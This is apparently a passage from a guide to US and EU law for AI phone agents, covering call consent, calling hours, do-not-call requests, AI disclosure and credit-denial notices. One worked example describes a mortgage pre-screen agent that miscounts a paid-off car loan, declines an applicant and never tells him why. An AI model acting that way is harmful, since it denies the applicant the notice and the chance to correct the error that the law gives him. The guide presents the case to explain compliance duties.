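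| | Mortgage call-back | Clinic reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Probably telemarketing, because it promotes a loan | Information about a visit |
| Consent | Signed written consent to artificial-voice sales calls | Ordinary consent, normally given with the phone number |
| Permitted hours | 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. in the recipient's time zone for unsolicited sales calls | No specific federal limit |
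| Start of the call | The lender's name, then an automated way to opt out | The clinic's name |

The mortgage applicant who calls at 2:10 p.m. and asks for a call back has consented to that call in the ordinary sense. The lender could argue that returning his call isn't telemarketing, but that argument is weaker if the agent also tries to book a meeting with a loan officer. Getting written consent during the first call is safer. The FCC accepts a voice recording as an electronic signature, so the agent can read him the terms and record his agreement. The terms must include a statement that he can get the loan without agreeing to the calls.

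In 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that the statute itself doesn't require written consent for such calls. A national lender would still be wise to get written consent, because courts elsewhere may disagree.

The applicant has four years to sue, but a lender that deletes its audio after 30 days loses the recording of his consent. It should store that part of the audio separately, with the exact wording and date of the consent.

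The federal limit on calling hours probably doesn't apply when a caller has asked to be called back. But if he phones at 8:57 p.m. and the Routine takes six minutes, the agent should first ask whether a call after 9 p.m. is all right. Some states are stricter. In Florida, for example, sales calls must end by 8 p.m. An area code doesn't reliably show the caller's time zone, because people keep their numbers when they move.

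The lender might be tempted to call again months later because of what the agent remembers. Suppose the caller doesn't take out a loan, but his record still includes his plan to buy a house in the summer. An inquiry lets a company make sales calls to a number on the national do-not-call list for only three months, a period that here ends on 12 April 2027. After that, the lender needs his signed permission. It needs his consent to the artificial voice both before and after that date. A record of his interest in a mortgage doesn't count as permission or consent.

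### Reminders, and people who say stop

A patient who gives a clinic her number has normally consented to calls about her care. Certain healthcare calls to cell phones are also exempt from the consent requirement, but a voice agent would have trouble meeting the conditions. The call must be free to the recipient, last no more than a minute, and contain no billing or advertising. The clinic may call a patient under this exemption only once a day and three times a week. A three-minute conversation about a waitlist slot is too long, and a duplicate reminder would break the daily limit. The clinic should therefore rely on consent, and ask people joining the waitlist whether an AI agent may call them with openings.

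People can withdraw consent in any reasonable way, such as by saying "please don't ring me again". They don't have to press a particular key or use a particular word. The business must act on the request as soon as it practicably can, and within ten business days, so a request made on 12 January 2027 must be met by 27 January. The FCC has postponed a broader rule until 31 January 2027. Under that rule, a person who objects to one kind of automated call from a company would generally be treated as objecting to its other automated calls.

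When someone asks to stop receiving sales calls, the agent should add the request to a do-not-call list shared by every Routine and batch call, rather than store it in a memory record. The request lasts five years under the FCC's rules, but if preferences in memory fade with time, as they do by default in Salesforce's product, the agent might start calling again after a few months.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

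The EU's AI Act has required this disclosure since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious from the context. The disclosure must be clear and come by the start of the first interaction. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

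An agent with a realistic voice that greets a customer by name and asks about his house move isn't obviously an AI, so the Dublin internet provider's agent should identify itself as one at the start. The duty falls on the provider of the AI system, which could be ElevenLabs, the business, or both, depending on who built the agent and whose name it runs under. The simplest way to comply is to put the disclosure in the agent's fixed greeting, where a personalized first message can't replace it.

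The GDPR, not Article 50, governs whether the agent must mention that it remembers earlier calls. It also governs how long the business can keep the record and when it must erase it.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. In 2026 California passed AB 1609, which requires businesses with annual revenue above $500 million to disclose when a customer is dealing with a customer service chatbot instead of a person. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, customers also have a right to request a human agent through the website during business hours. It is unclear from the summary whether a phone agent counts as a chatbot, but a large business has little to gain from not disclosing one.

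### If the mortgage pre-screen turns someone down

The Routine counted a car loan the applicant had already paid off, put his debts at 45% of his income, and never called him back. In the United States, his right to an explanation depends on whether he had applied for credit or only asked about it.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. An application can be oral if the lender normally accepts oral applications. If the caller's 12 January call counted as a completed application, the notice was due by 11 February, and the Routine's failure to notify him would break the rule.

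If he had only asked whether he might qualify, he may have no right to a notice. An inquiry becomes an application when the lender evaluates his information, decides to decline and tells him so, and this Routine evaluated and declined without telling him. The lender should send a notice anyway, because he needs one just as much. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" is a standard reason on the regulator's sample form, but adding the $600 car payment would let him spot the mistake.

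If the lender relies on a credit report to turn him down, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the company that supplied the report and tell him that he can get a free copy and dispute errors. The lender's own memory record of a 2025 phone call generally isn't a credit report. He could correct an error at a credit bureau and still be refused because of the same error in the memory record, which he may never see.

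In the EU he would have stronger rights. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, and the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can make such a decision if, for instance, it is necessary for a contract or the applicant explicitly consents. He can then give his side, contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. EU mortgage rules also require the lender to tell him promptly that it has rejected his application and, where relevant, that the decision was automated.

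Adding a loan officer at the end doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on the score. An officer who approves every "Debts too high, decline?" message is unlikely to change that. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, which for this applicant would have to include the car loan.

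The AI Act also classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A fixed 43% limit written in ordinary code might not count as AI, but the language model that extracts his income and debts from the conversation does, and a lender could have trouble arguing that the model plays no part in the evaluation. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI, so it applies even if the AI Act does not.
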